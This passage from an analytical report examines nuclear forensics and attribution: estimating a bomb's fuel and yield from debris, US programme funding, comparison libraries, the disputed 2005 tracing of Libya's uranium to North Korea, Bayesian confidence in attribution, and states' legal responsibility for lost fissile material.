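| Norman and colleagues, 2026 | 4 | Caesium-137, corrected | 9.1 ± 4.5 |

Selby and colleagues put most of the uncertainty in the 1945 result down to the samples, whose efficiencies varied by about 20 per cent.

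The formula also assumes that all the fissions happened in plutonium, but some of the bomb's natural uranium fissioned too. Norman and colleagues cite an estimate of 14.5 kilotons from plutonium and 6.5 from uranium. On those figures, about 13 per cent of the plutonium fissioned, but the formula would give 18 per cent and a total yield of 19.8 kilotons instead of 21, a much larger error in the efficiency than in the yield. Harold Beck and colleagues, quoted in Ketterer (2023), also put the share of plutonium that fissioned below the zirconium result, at about 15 per cent.

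### From the fuel to the kind of device

Trinity is an unusually easy case because the analysts already knew what the fuel was and how much the bomb contained. After a terrorist attack, analysts would know neither, but they could reverse the calculation and estimate the amount of fuel from the yield, which blast damage and seismic records would give, and the efficiency, which debris would give. Other governments could compare this estimate with the amount missing from their stores, which would help show whether thieves still had enough for a second bomb.

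The type of fuel, its isotopes, the efficiency and the yield would also help weapons scientists judge whether the bomb was a military weapon or a crude device. A military weapon must have come from a state's arsenal, by transfer or theft. A crude device would suggest that the group had obtained fissile material and built the bomb itself.

An error of 10 or 20 per cent in the estimated yield would probably make little difference to the judgement of whether a weapon was efficient or crude, but a badly chosen indicator such as caesium could make an efficient weapon look crude.

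### How long the answers take

Exact American timetables for this work are secret, so Baxter started from the IAEA's schedule for seized material and allowed for the extra difficulty of working with debris. He also used a timeline by the American Physical Society and the American Association for the Advancement of Science, in which results take from a week to several months.

| Time after the explosion | What investigators could realistically have |
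|---|---|
| Minutes | Place, time and rough size |
| Hours | Confirmation that the explosion was nuclear, probably the type of fuel, and the first samples |
| About a week | Early laboratory results that rule out some sources |
| Three weeks to three months | A firm account of the fuel and, if comparison data exist, its likely source |

Baxter calls even the last line optimistic. He may be too pessimistic about the laboratories, since the National Academies committee found that the Air Force centre responsible for detecting nuclear explosions and its partner laboratories had saved time by doing several tasks at once. The committee also thought simple field measurements could give analysts an earlier start. But tests of the system have been easy. In the exercises the National Academies reviewed in 2010, the laboratories had advance notice and fairly good data, and they still took longer than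 the government wanted.

### The American programme

The Department of Homeland Security opened a National Technical Nuclear Forensics Center in October 2006, the month of North Korea's first nuclear test. The weapons laboratories of the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), part of the Energy Department, did much of the analysis, and the Air Force, the FBI and the intelligence agencies also had roles. In 2010 Congress passed the Nuclear Forensics and Attribution Act, which made the centre legally responsible for planning, exercises and coordination.

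The National Academies report *Nuclear Forensics: A Capability at Risk* (2010) accepted that the United States could analyse both seized material and debris, but warned that this capability would decline without strong leadership, careful planning and more money. The programme relied almost entirely on people and leftover funds from other programmes. An NNSA official told the reviewers that "everyone wants to buy wine by the glass", meaning that people wanted to use the capability without paying to maintain it.

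The 2021 National Academies committee found that the programme had improved substantially until the end of 2016. The Trump administration then shifted its attention from terrorism to Russia and China, and in 2017 and 2018 Homeland Security and a Defense Department agency cut their forensics funding. The committee wrote that Homeland Security's leaders "effectively abdicated" the centre's responsibilities. Staff on loan returned to their own agencies. In April 2021, Homeland Security still had not issued a five-year plan that was due by October 2019.

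Some of the damage began earlier, in 2015, when Homeland Security stopped recruiting for a fellowship that trained graduate students in nuclear forensics. It said it had met its target and that one graduate had failed to find a job in the programme. The committee called the decision surprising, since experienced staff who retire have to be replaced.

The committee found only a few people who could explain how the parts of a working system should fit together. In August 2019 the agencies held an exercise called Pathfinder to test how they would share information after an explosion, but they had to reduce its scope. Several officials assumed that secrecy rules would be set aside in a real emergency. The committee thought this was a mistake and wanted the agencies to practise sharing secret data beforehand. It also found that laboratories calculated and expressed uncertainty in different ways,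 which could mislead a president comparing their results.

Its main recommendations were:

- some exercises without notice, involving senior officials and testing the whole system;
- a frank assessment at least every two years from the people who do the work, sent to the White House and Congress;
- stable funding, and a new version of the student fellowship;
- better plans for collecting samples, including research on drones.

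On 19 January 2021, his last full day in office, President Trump signed a memorandum that moved several of Homeland Security's forensic duties to the NNSA. The committee welcomed it as a good start. Congress had not yet changed the 2010 Act, so for a time Homeland Security was still legally responsible for work that the NNSA was preparing to take over. Jay Tilden and Dallas Boyd, two NNSA officials, wrote in The National Interest that the government as a whole spent less than $100 million on nuclear forensics in 2019, and that the NNSA had more than doubled its own forensics funding in two years.

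The committee reviewed the programme halfway through this move, so its findings are weak evidence of how well the United States could analyse debris in 2026. The international exercise that ended in May 2026 only partly fills this gap, because it used uranium from fictional crime scenes and did not test fallout collection. Funding for forensics has followed the White House's priorities before, so it is a reason for concern that the 2025 National Security Strategy, as Henry Sokolski observes, does not mention the spread of nuclear weapons. This omission does not show that anyone has cut the budget or the staff.

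Foreign governments can also read these reviews. The National Academies committee wanted the United States to publicise its large exercises because a visible capability deters better. But published warnings that the capability is at risk may weaken its deterrent effect on a supplier, even if Congress needs to hear them.

### Whether slow answers can still deter

Baxter mainly objects that a president could not wait for laboratory results. He looked at 263 terrorist attacks between 1990 and 2004 that killed at least 50 people or injured more than 100, and measured how soon the government acted against the attackers. The median was 12 days and the average 22. For the 54 attacks he classes as chemical, biological or radiological, the median was 10 days and the average 19. The attackers were known in only 37 per cent of those cases, compared with 85 per cent of conventional attacks, but the governments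 acted anyway. If a firm forensic answer takes at least 21 days, governments would usually retaliate before they had it.

His data are a rough guide at best. He counted arrests and small-arms attacks as retaliation along with missile strikes, and in a long civil war some of these would have happened without the terrorist attack. He also left out cases where the response came on the same day. He doesn't list the 54 unconventional attacks, a surprisingly large number on that scale. About a fifth of the responses took more than 30 days, and one took 164, so governments can sometimes wait.

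The more important difficulty is that Baxter assessed action against the group that carried out the attack, while the American warnings are also meant to deter its supplier. A president could bomb the terrorists' camps within two weeks and punish the supplier three months later. Libya, for example, agreed to pay the families of the Lockerbie victims about 15 years after the bombing. Baxter partly accepts this, writing that forensics could be very useful, perhaps even necessary, against a third party if the attacked state is patient enough.

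A supplier deciding whether to sell a bomb has little reason to care exactly when it would be punished. Delay weakens the threat only if it makes punishment less likely or less severe. Suppose a regime expects a 40 per cent chance of being overthrown if investigators trace the bomb to it in a week, and a 30 per cent chance if they take three months, because allies may lose interest or the evidence may look stale. Its expected loss falls by a quarter, but a 30 per cent chance of losing power should still deter nearly any seller.

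Baxter's objection is stronger if the president punishes the wrong state during the first few weeks. The real supplier might then escape punishment, since a country that has just started one war may not want to admit its mistake and start another. A supplier with an obvious enemy to take the blame could even count on this. Early laboratory results offer some protection. If the debris shows the fuel was plutonium, for example, investigators can rule out suspects that have only highly enriched uranium, weeks before they can identify the source.

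Speed matters more for preventing a second attack than for punishing the first. Tilden and Boyd argue that quickly tracing the material would let the United States press the source government to say whether more was missing. A finding after three months might still support punishment, but any second bomb could have exploded by then.

Michael Miller's *Nuclear Attribution as Deterrence* (2007) also puts less weight on speed. Miller judged the technology well developed but not foolproof, and thought it provided little deterrence at the time. He expected more benefit from publicising it and letting other countries help assess the evidence. Involving foreign scientists would probably delay the answer, but would also make it harder for the accused government to dismiss it as an American invention.

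## Naming a source: comparison samples, intelligence and stated confidence

Foreign scientists checking an American finding would want to see how the laboratory got from a measurement to a country. A mass spectrometer gives ratios and concentrations, none of which identifies a country the way a serial number identifies a gun. Analysts can look for a match among samples from known sources, or they can rule those sources out and consider who is left. Both methods depend on whose material they already have on file. In 2005 American officials named North Korea as the source of uranium found in Libya, although they had no North Korean uranium to compare it with. Later evidence supports only part of what they told their allies.

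### Libraries of known material

Analysts compare an unknown sample with a comparison library, a collection of samples or data from known sources. Marks, Fitzgerald and colleagues, who work on these libraries at Livermore and other American institutions, define a national nuclear forensics library as a system of expertise and communication as well as information. A country's experts can answer questions about its data while keeping the data secret. For example, foreign police could send measurements of seized material, and the country's scientists could say whether the material is consistent with what the country has held.

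*Galaxy Serpent*, by Borgardt and Wong, describes an online exercise in which teams from various countries built model libraries from published data on spent reactor fuel, then judged whether material from an imaginary seizure was consistent with their own library. The players had no reason to lie about the result. A government that had lost the material would, so anyone relying on its report of no match has to trust that government to be honest.

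The United States therefore also collects data on other countries' material. In MIT Technology Review, Allison lists Cold War weapons tests, commercial deals, scientific exchanges and covert means as sources of this data. In 2006 the government began a Nuclear Materials Information Program to combine what it knows about nuclear holdings worldwide and their security. But in 2010 a National Academies review found that some agencies did not share their databases. The 2021 National Academies committee still saw a need for more work, and suggested software that would let an analyst query a secret database without seeing its contents.

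The same committee thought a complete collection of the world's nuclear material was impossible and unnecessary. Scientists who understand the traces each production method leaves can predict roughly what a plant's uranium should look like without having a sample. A prediction is a weaker basis for an accusation than a real sample. Livermore's models, for example, could not identify the reactor the Ruse uranium came from.

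### Why a state would file evidence against itself

An international library would fill some of the gaps. *Before the First Bomb Goes Off* (Decker 2011), a Harvard discussion paper, supports one and cites a joint group of the American Physical Society and the American Association for the Advancement of Science that also supported the idea. The group wanted the library to cover storage sites and production processes as well as the material itself.

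Allison, who wrote the foreword, asks why a state would catalogue its material if the catalogue could later help convict it. Part of his answer is that states that guard their material well would be treated more leniently, as he had already proposed. He adds that a state unwilling to meet his conditions would put itself on the list of suspects.

The threat of suspicion would work only if most states had joined. If Russia, Pakistan and North Korea all stayed out, their absence would be weak evidence against any one of them. States also have innocent reasons to refuse to join. Decker points out that samples can reveal the characteristics of a country's weapons, that a government may not want to disclose what its spies have learned about other countries' plants, and that fuel companies have trade secrets.

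To address the secrecy problem, she proposes leaving the samples in their own countries and having a trusted third party coordinate the system. States could agree beforehand on emergency access to encrypted data. A state could still submit false data, but the scientists' joint group thought that faking entries would be costly and that a fake, if discovered, would be evidence of bad intent.

Decker also argues that a library can clear innocent states. This should appeal to the United States, which owns much of the world's fissile material and has not always kept track of it. In 2009 the Energy Department's inspector general reviewed 40 domestic facilities and reported that the department could not accurately account for certain nuclear materials at 15 of them. If terrorists used uranium that resembled American uranium, the US government would want a trusted way to show that the material came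 from somewhere else.

Comparison samples have helped clear a state of one suspicion. Inspectors found particles of enriched uranium on equipment in Libya, which Libya blamed on the equipment's foreign makers. In May 2005 Pakistan gave the inspectors some centrifuge parts to test. According to the IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2008), the results and other information from Pakistan supported Libya's account. By then Khan had confessed and Pakistan had little left to hide about the centrifuges, so the case doesn't show that a state would volunteer samples before anyone suspected it.

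These incentives are strongest for states that trust their own guards. A library would probably fill first with samples from the countries least likely to lose material. That would help analysts rule those countries out as sources, but it would leave the worst gaps where the risk is greatest. This may be why *Nuclear Attribution as Deterrence* calls a database of nuclear fingerprints useful but predicts that it will add very little deterrence. For careless states, Decker looks to fields such as product safety and medical liability, where lower penalties or rewards persuade people to cooperate even after admitting a fault.

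A tag added to nuclear material could also help identify its source. After the Lockerbie bombing, governments agreed on a treaty that requires makers of plastic explosives to add a chemical that helps detectors find the explosives but doesn't identify who made them. Decker reports that the technology to tag nuclear material exists. But tagging new uranium would not help trace the roughly 1,600 tons of highly enriched uranium that already existed in 2010.

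### The uranium from Libya

Khan's network delivered two small cylinders of uranium hexafluoride, the compound that centrifuges enrich, to Libya in September 2000 and a large one in February 2001. Libya gave up its weapons programme in December 2003 and handed over 1.87 tons of the compound to the United States the next month, according to an Associated Press report on CBS News. None of it was enriched.

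Investigators at first thought the material came from Pakistan. A Malaysian police report, citing American and British intelligence, said a shipment had gone from Pakistan to Libya in 2001. During 2004 suspicion shifted to North Korea, though an IAEA official told the Arms Control Association that the agency had "uncorroborated information" and no "proof".

In early February 2005, American officials sounded much surer that the uranium came from North Korea. The New York Times' *Tests Said to Tie Deal on Uranium to North Korea* quotes one who put the certainty at "90 percent or better". Scientists at Oak Ridge National Laboratory had tested the material for months, but they had no known North Korean sample to compare it with. They identified North Korea by ruling out Pakistan and other suspects, which officials admitted was less certain than a direct match.

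Other newspapers reported different evidence. The Washington Times (2005) reported that an Energy Department assessment had found radioactive traces from Yongbyon, North Korea's main nuclear site, on several canisters. Arms Control Wonk (2005), a specialist blog, pointed out that The Washington Post and The New York Times gave completely different scientific grounds for the same conclusion. The two kinds of evidence could support each other, but nobody outside the government could check either.

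In *Not So Fast*, an article for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, Jon Wolfsthal (2005) found weaknesses in both lines of evidence. The elimination relied on uranium-234, a rare isotope whose share varies slightly between ores. Wolfsthal reported that it can also vary widely within one mine, so the scientists might have ruled out the real source because they had sampled the wrong part of it. The uranium could also have come from a mine the United States had never sampled. Or North Korea might have exported ore to Pakistan, which had large conversion plants and turned it into hexafluoride. The traces on the canisters showed some link with North Korea, but they could have rubbed off other equipment, or the canisters could have passed through North Korea with somebody else's uranium inside.

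The dispute over Pakistan's part began in March, when Fox News summarised a Washington Post report in which two American officials said that North Korea had supplied the hexafluoride to Pakistan, which then sold it to Libya. They knew of no evidence that North Korea was aware of the sale to Libya. According to the Post, White House officials had left Pakistan's role as buyer and seller out of their briefings to Asian allies because Pakistan was helping the United States hunt al Qaeda. The briefing paper mentioned Pakistan once, as the source of press reports that the uranium was North Korean.

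The White House replied that its account was accurate and that the briefers had made clear the sale went through Khan's network. A South Korean official quoted in the Los Angeles Times' *‘Intelligence Fiasco’ Stirs Up the Korean Peninsula* (2005) partly agreed. He called the Post's story "70% correct", saying the Americans had disclosed Pakistan's involvement but exaggerated North Korea's guilt.

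### What later investigators found

In March 2005 a Western diplomat told the Los Angeles Times that the IAEA's own tests had shown nothing to indicate a North Korean source, and Arms Control Wonk's *Did the Bush Administration Lie to Allies about North Korea?* (2005) described the agency's attempt to reproduce the American result as inconclusive. By September 2008 the IAEA had compared impurities in the hexafluoride with similar materials in historical databases and found no match. That result would be expected if the uranium came from North Korea and the databases had nothing like it, but also if it came from any other unsampled source. The agency had also by September 2008 worked out the route the cylinders took.

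The UN panel that monitored sanctions on North Korea went further in its *Report of the Panel of Experts established pursuant to resolution 1874 (2009)* (May 2011), writing that government agencies and independent experts agreed that North Korea was the source of the two tons, via Khan's network. This claim is stronger than the evidence the panel cites, which includes the 2008 report in which the IAEA could not confirm any origin.

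Four months later the IAEA gave a more careful answer, reporting that all three cylinders had passed through North Korea on their way to Libya. The agency still could not confirm where the hexafluoride came from, but it thought the contents of the large cylinder had "very likely" come from North Korea and that the contents of the two small ones had not. Albright and Brannan (2011), in *ISIS Analysis of IAEA Safeguards Report*, note that the agency had never addressed the question so directly. The agency reported no new laboratory match, so it probably changed its view more because of the shipping route than the chemistry.

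This supports the American scientists' view of the large cylinder, which held most of the material. It also supports Wolfsthal's warning about the canisters, because North Korean traces on a small cylinder would have been genuine but misleading about its contents.

The record is much weaker on whether North Korea sold the uranium to Libya, as Litwak and others say it did. North Korea may have sold it to Pakistan or to Khan without knowing where it would go. Bush's October 2006 warning would cover a sale to either government, but Hadley's would not.

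### How a thin library produces false confidence

Analysts can use Bayes' rule to calculate how much a laboratory result should change the probability they assign to each possible source. They multiply each source's probability before the test by the chance that its material would produce the measured signature. They then divide each product by the sum of all the products to get the probabilities after the test.

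In a hypothetical case, an analyst has samples from sources A and B and allows a 20 per cent chance that the material came from neither.

| Source | Before the test | Chance of this signature | Product | After the test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.30 | 0.81 |
| B | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.03 | 0.08 |
| Not in the library | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.04 | 0.11 |

The products add up to 0.37, so the probability of A is 0.30 ÷ 0.37, or about 81 per cent. The result depends heavily on the 20 per cent allowed for sources outside the library. If the analyst changes it, but still thinks A and B likely in the ratio 5 to 3, the same measurement gives very different answers:

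| Weight on "not in the library" before the test | Probability of A after the test | Probability of "not in the library" after the test |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.91 | 0 |
| 0.05 | 0.89 | 0.02 |
| 0.2 | 0.81 | 0.11 |
| 0.5 | 0.61 | 0.33 |
| 0.8 | 0.31 | 0.66 |

An analyst who forgets about unlisted sources will report 91 per cent confidence. If the sources in the library account for only half of the prior probability, the correct figure is 61 per cent. The mistake is easy to make because software that searches a library for the best match always finds one, even when the true source is missing. The 61 per cent figure also assumes a 0.2 probability that an unlisted source would produce this signature, which the analyst has to guess because nobody has measured that source's material.

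Elimination has a different weakness, which is that it cannot distinguish between unsampled sources. In a second invented example, closer to the Libyan case, the analyst starts with a 60 per cent chance that the uranium came from a sampled source, 30 per cent that it came from North Korea and 10 per cent that it came from some other unsampled source. The probability of finding the signature is 0.02 in sampled material and 0.2 in unsampled material. Finding it raises North Korea's probability from 30 to 65 per cent and the other unsampled source's from 10 to 22. North Korea is still three times as likely as the other unsampled source, because the laboratory had no sample from either. Even if the test ruled out every sampled source, North Korea's probability would reach only 75 per cent.

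To reach 90 per cent, the analyst would need other evidence that the material came from North Korea. The American official may have had some, such as the traces on the canisters or a shipping record. But in that case the figure reflected the whole investigation, and presenting it as the result of laboratory tests made the chemical evidence sound stronger than it was.

Decker quotes another estimate, from Cristina Hansell of the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies, that investigators can trace fissile material to a nation "with 60 to 75 percent likelihood". A single range for all cases is hard to interpret, because the chance of success should be much higher for a country whose material is on file than for one without samples to compare. Some signatures also fit several sources or change when a plant processes the material again.

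### Joining the laboratory with intelligence

Bayes' rule also applies to intelligence. In the first illustration, suppose an intercepted message is four times as likely if the material came from A as if it came from anywhere else. The message then raises the probability that A was the source from 81 to 94 per cent.

The calculation is valid only if the new evidence is independent of the old. If the people in the message were repeating a leaked laboratory report, the message adds nothing and the answer is still 81 per cent. The Pakistani press reports in the White House briefing paper raise this problem, because a reader could not tell whether the journalists had their own sources or had heard the story from somebody who knew of the American suspicions.

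The people who combine the evidence therefore need to know how each side got its results. The National Academies committee proposed a programme to train intelligence analysts in weapon design and materials, keep some American weapon designers informed about foreign programmes, and bring the two groups together regularly. They would also routinely analyse foreign samples, which would add to the databases and give both groups practice before a crisis.

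Intelligence is also the main way to find out who had the material after it left the plant. Libya's earlier dealings show how uranium can be mined in one country, processed in another and owned by a third. Libya bought 2,263 tonnes of uranium concentrate from Niger between 1978 and 1981. In 1985 it sent about 100 kilograms of concentrate to the Soviet Union, which returned 56 kilograms of uranium as hexafluoride and other compounds. If that concentrate came from Niger, the returned uranium's isotopes might have pointed to a mine there and its impurities to a Soviet plant, even though it belonged to Libya.

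A theft from Libya's stores would have been Libya's failure, whatever the chemical analysis showed. Decker wants investigators to trace everyone who handled the material, from the reactor to the last owner, partly because this would show where security had failed.

Documents can mislead investigators too. In 2002 Libya secretly bought uranium compounds to use as laboratory standards. It later gave the IAEA the supplier's name, but officials in the country where the company claimed to be based said the labels were false. The IAEA was still looking for the real source in 2008.

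### Being believed

A false accusation could start a war with the wrong country. If a president retaliated whenever investigators were 81 per cent sure, and they judged their confidence correctly, about one in five retaliations would hit the wrong country. The National Academies committee added that the United States might need its forensics to stop another government from retaliating against the wrong country after an attack elsewhere.

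Mistakes in naming the source also weaken deterrence. Suppose a regime expects an 80 per cent chance of blame if it sells terrorists a bomb, and a 20 per cent chance if they get one from somebody else. If it thinks they will find another seller anyway, refusing the sale lowers its risk of blame by only 60 percentage points. A regime that Washington already suspects has less to gain from refusing, because it is more likely to be blamed for a bomb it didn't supply.

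Even a correct finding may fail to persuade other governments. In 2005, many remembered the American case for invading Iraq two years earlier. Fox News recounts that the White House had concealed dissent on nearly every element of the intelligence in that case. The conservative South Korean newspaper Chosun Ilbo ran an editorial on the Libyan uranium under the headline "Did Washington Lie to Seoul?", and South Korea's ruling party accused the Bush administration of distorting intelligence. The State Department denied misleading anyone.

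The briefings were meant to increase pressure on North Korea. Instead, soon after news of them appeared, North Korea announced that it had nuclear weapons and would leave the six-country talks on its programme. Charles Pritchard, a former American envoy to the talks, thought the announcement was "absolutely linked" to the briefers' trip, although North Korea may have had other reasons.

China had also doubted American claims that North Korea had a programme to enrich uranium. In November 2010 North Korea showed a visiting American scientist, Siegfried Hecker, a plant with about 2,000 centrifuges. So American intelligence was right that North Korea was pursuing enrichment and probably right about the source of most of Libya's hexafluoride. The trouble in 2005 came largely from what officials left out and how certain they sounded. Their allies might have more readily accepted the more modest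 claim that the uranium was probably North Korean, that it had passed through Pakistani hands, and that nobody knew whether North Korea had agreed to supply Libya.

Decker's main proposal is for governments to agree on a procedure before an attack, including how long investigators should have, how much cooperation they can expect and what they must prove. She thinks that starting a process and then abandoning it, as governments did in the months before the Iraq war, can be worse than having none. In 2011 she suggested developing the procedure within the Global Initiative to Combat Nuclear Terrorism, a partnership of more than 80 countries that the United States and Russia founded in 2006. Nuclear security cooperation between the two has since broken down, which makes this much harder.

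The United States could still act on its own evidence, and Decker concedes that a country with advanced forensics might be tempted to. But sanctions and a search for a second bomb would need other countries' help. Those governments would have to decide whether to trust an American probability estimate without seeing all the samples and intelligence behind it.

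## Establishing a state's fault and choosing the response

Even if other governments accept that the uranium in a terrorist bomb came from a particular country, they still have to decide what, if anything, its government did wrong. It may have sold the uranium, ignored a theft it knew about, or lost it despite good guards, and the legal consequences differ. The attacked state then needs a response it can carry out without making a second explosion more likely.

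No international court can try a state for terrorism. As Maogoto explains in *The Apple Does Not Fall Far from the Tree*, terrorism is a criminal offence, and international criminal law does not apply to states. But a state that breaks an obligation to other states is responsible to them and has to repair the harm.

### When a group's attack counts as the state's act

The usual rules for holding a state responsible are in the International Law Commission's *Draft Articles on Responsibility of States for Internationally Wrongful Acts* (2001). The Commission is a body of lawyers that drafts rules for the United Nations. Its articles are not a treaty, but courts and governments widely rely on them. Under the articles, a state commits a wrongful act when an "action or omission" legally counts as its own and breaches one of its obligations.

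A private group's acts normally don't count as a state's. The main exception, in Article 8 of the International Law Commission's text, applies when the group acts on the state's instructions or under its direction or control. The International Court of Justice (ICJ), which hears disputes between states, set a strict test of control in a 1986 case about the contras, rebels fighting the government of Nicaragua. The United States had paid, trained and armed them. The judges held it responsible for giving this help, but not for the contras' own abuses, because it did not have "effective control" of the operations in which the abuses took place.

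By that test, if North Korea sold terrorists a bomb and left them to choose the target, the explosion would probably not count as North Korea's own act, though North Korea would be responsible for the sale. The distinction matters less for compensation than for the right to use force, because a state owes compensation for harm caused by its own wrongful act, and an explosion is the obvious result of selling a bomb to people who want to use it.

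The rule for a state's own officials is much stricter because their official acts count as the state's even when they disobey orders. In 1914 two Mexican officers shot a Frenchman, Jean-Baptiste Caire, who had refused to give them money. A claims commission later held Mexico responsible because the officers had used their rank and their barracks. A Pakistani officer who used his authority to remove a warhead and gave it to terrorists might make Pakistan legally responsible, even if the government knew nothing about it. Pakistan probably would not be responsible for a theft by a guard who climbed the fence on his day off.

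### Carelessness as a breach

States also have a duty of due diligence, which means taking reasonable care to stop people on their territory from harming other states. A state can breach this duty without helping the attackers.

In 1946, mines in Albanian waters in the Corfu Channel damaged two British destroyers and killed more than 40 sailors. Britain could not prove who had laid them. The International Court of Justice still held Albania responsible in 1949, because nobody could have laid the mines without Albania noticing, and Albania should have warned the ships. The court ordered Albania to pay about £844,000, which it did not settle until the 1990s.

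This case would help an attacked state that has no direct evidence of what the source government knew, because judges can infer knowledge from the circumstances. They would not, however, infer it from location alone. Tracing stolen uranium to a Russian plant would not show that the Russian government knew about the theft, but a series of ignored alarms at the plant might.

Even if the attacked state proves carelessness, it may get no compensation. In 2007 the ICJ found that Serbia had failed to do what it could to prevent the genocide at Srebrenica in 1995. It ordered no payment, because the evidence did not show that Serbian efforts would have averted the killings.

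The same question of cause would arise after a nuclear theft. In the earlier illustration, a security package cuts the yearly chance of a leak from 2 per cent to 0.5 per cent. If a government did without the package and suffered a leak, there is a 75 per cent chance that the package would have prevented it (1.5 ÷ 2). A court that needed only to find this more likely than not would make the government pay. For the corrupt government whose risk would fall only to 1.8 per cent, the chance is 10 per cent, and that government would owe nothing. So the worse a country's institutions are, the harder it can be to show that any particular failure caused the theft.

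### The duties to secure nuclear material

A general duty of care leaves plenty of room to argue about how many guards are enough. Three instruments contain more specific duties.

| Instrument | What a state must do | Main gap | Who enforces it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security Council Resolution 1540 (2004) | Give no support to non-state groups seeking weapons of mass destruction, outlaw their efforts, and account for and protect material | No definition of adequate protection and no deadline | A committee reviews states' reports, but only the Council can impose penalties |
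| Nuclear terrorism convention (in force since 2007) | Make nuclear terrorism a crime, prosecute or extradite suspects, and make every effort to protect radioactive material | Does not cover attacks by states | National courts try suspects; disputes between members can go to arbitration and then the ICJ, unless a member has opted out |
| Convention on physical protection, as amended (in force since 2016) | Protect civilian material in use, storage and transport, and help recover stolen material | Excludes military material | Members themselves, with the ICJ available for disputes unless a member has opted out |

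Resolution 1540 is the clearest source of a duty to guard military stocks, where a finished bomb would come from. The amended convention has detailed principles for civilian material, but members need apply them only "insofar as is reasonable and practicable". NTI points out that the nuclear terrorism convention covers only acts by individuals, although its members must take measures to keep unauthorised people away from nuclear material.

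The Arms Control Association's *A Convention on Nuclear Security*, written before the 2016 amendment took effect, criticises the two treaties as narrow and vague and finds that the Security Council's resolutions have little bearing on the daily work of guarding material. Enforcement mostly consists of encouraging states to comply. UN Geneva's *Nuclear terror threat has never been so high* (2026) reports that the UN's counter-terrorism office and the European Union are helping governments join and apply the nuclear terrorism convention.

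Litwak expects a violation of Resolution 1540 to go to the Security Council for punishment. But Russia could veto a penalty against itself, and China could veto one against Pakistan or North Korea. In 2024 a Russian veto ended the UN panel that had monitored sanctions on North Korea and reported on Libya's uranium. Decker notes that the permanent members can also veto enforcement of an ICJ judgment.

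The date of a theft could matter too. A state breaches an obligation only if the obligation bound it at the time. If thieves took the Ruse uranium soon after its last purification in 1993, the theft came more than ten years before Resolution 1540. Russia could argue that neither the resolution nor the amended convention applied to its guards in the 1990s. It would have more trouble explaining why it failed to report a theft that it discovered later, since the amended convention requires members to inform the other countries concerned as soon as possible. Governments don't always report even the nuclear material they intercept. IAEA officials told Decker in 2006 that they had sometimes learned of interceptions from the press.

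Individual thieves and smugglers have often had little to fear either. Decker describes a smuggler of highly enriched uranium who reportedly bribed his way out of custody in Georgia. A court in Armenia then sentenced him to several months in prison, and he received an amnesty. In 2007, Anne-Marie Slaughter and Thomas Wright proposed making illicit nuclear transfers a crime against humanity, so that the International Criminal Court could try the people responsible. The United States and Russia have not joined that court. A 2009 bill in Congress would have directed the U.S. government to press for the change at the UN, but it did not become law.

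### Grading guilt

Decker wants governments to agree on a scale of guilt before an attack. A state's guilt would depend on what it did, what effect this had and what it intended, and any doubt about these would reduce the penalty.

She borrows her treatment of doubt from American courts, which require proof beyond reasonable doubt to convict someone of a crime but less proof in civil cases, where the usual penalty is money. On this model, being 81 per cent sure of the source could justify demanding compensation but not going to war.

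When judging the effect, Decker would count the harm the material could have done as well as the harm it did. A smuggler caught with a few grams would face a severe sentence, because small amounts add up. A state that lost uranium enriched to 85 per cent would face a heavier penalty than one that lost the same amount at 20 per cent, which would give countries a reason to keep less of the more dangerous material. An explosion would bring the heaviest penalties, including for people who had suspected the plot and not reported it.

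Intent is hardest to judge when a state has merely been careless. Decker would judge intent by whether the state followed agreed security standards. A government that ignored them could be guilty of wilful negligence, especially if other countries had offered to help it meet them. Joseph Biden, then a senator, proposed a similar standard in May 2007, in a passage Levi quotes. He wanted to hold accountable any country "willfully neglecting its responsibility" to secure its nuclear material.

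This works only if the standards exist and outsiders can check them. Decker admits that most existing standards are closer to guidance. She suggests that private groups could start by rating countries, and governments might later limit their nuclear trade with those that fail. Even a good rating would show only that the state had the right systems, and a guard who passed every background check could still take a bribe.

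Under civil nuclear law, the operator of a nuclear plant is strictly liable for accidents, meaning it pays for the damage whether or not it was at fault. Decker suggests that states could be liable for their fissile material in the same way. The main international treaty on civil nuclear liability, the Vienna Convention, supports the comparison because it also covers damage from stolen material, generally for up to 20 years after the theft. But many countries cap what the operator has to pay, and the system is for civilian installations.

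Strict liability between states also has a precedent. Under a 1972 treaty, a country that launches a satellite is liable for any damage the satellite does on the ground, regardless of fault. In 1978 a Soviet satellite with a nuclear reactor on board broke up over northern Canada and scattered radioactive debris. Canada asked for about C$6 million, and the Soviet Union settled for C$3 million in 1981. The Soviet government could hardly deny that the satellite was its own, and the sum was tiny. A state accused of supplying the uranium for a bomb that destroyed a city would have much more reason to fight the claim.

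Governments could combine strict liability with graded guilt by separating compensation from punishment. The source state would owe compensation even for a theft it was not at fault for, while sanctions or force would depend on how much it was at fault. Victims could then claim money without first inspecting the source state's security, an inspection that Pakistan, for one, would not allow. The United States would also be exposed to claims for its own lost material, but Decker thinks accepting this risk could be worthwhile if it discouraged other states from making fissile material.

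### Money, sanctions and control of the sites

Demanding compensation from a state is easier than collecting it. In the largest modern case, the Security Council took a share of Iraq's oil revenue after the country's defeat in 1991 to pay for damage from its invasion of Kuwait. The payments reached $52.4 billion by 2022, but collecting them required a defeated state and agreement among the permanent members. Libya paid $1.5 billion into a fund for American terrorism claims in 2008, largely because it wanted normal relations with the United States. Courts have awarded much less. In 2022 the ICJ ordered Uganda to pay the Democratic Republic of the Congo $325 million in war reparations, though the Congo had claimed more than $11 billion.

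A nuclear explosion in a large city could easily cost more than all of these together. Decker suggests raising some of the money in advance, through a tax on fissile material or compulsory insurance with higher premiums for badly guarded stocks. After an attack, governments could freeze the source state's foreign assets and its leaders' personal accounts, and divert money the state had set aside to buy arms. She acknowledges that sanctions have a mixed record, and that those imposed by groups of countries have worked only somewhat better than those imposed by one.

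Demanding control over the state's remaining material might be more useful. The Security Council also demanded this of Iraq after the 1991 war, and IAEA inspectors removed the country's highly enriched uranium. A government that wanted sanctions lifted could accept foreign guards, a full inventory or the removal of some of its stock. This would reduce the danger of another theft, which neither money nor bombing does directly.

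Seizing the sites by force is much harder to justify. After the explosions in the Corfu Channel, the British navy swept the mines without Albania's permission, partly to secure evidence. The ICJ ruled unanimously that the sweep violated Albanian sovereignty, even though it held Albania responsible for the explosions in the same judgment.

### Whether self-defence covers an attack on a careless state

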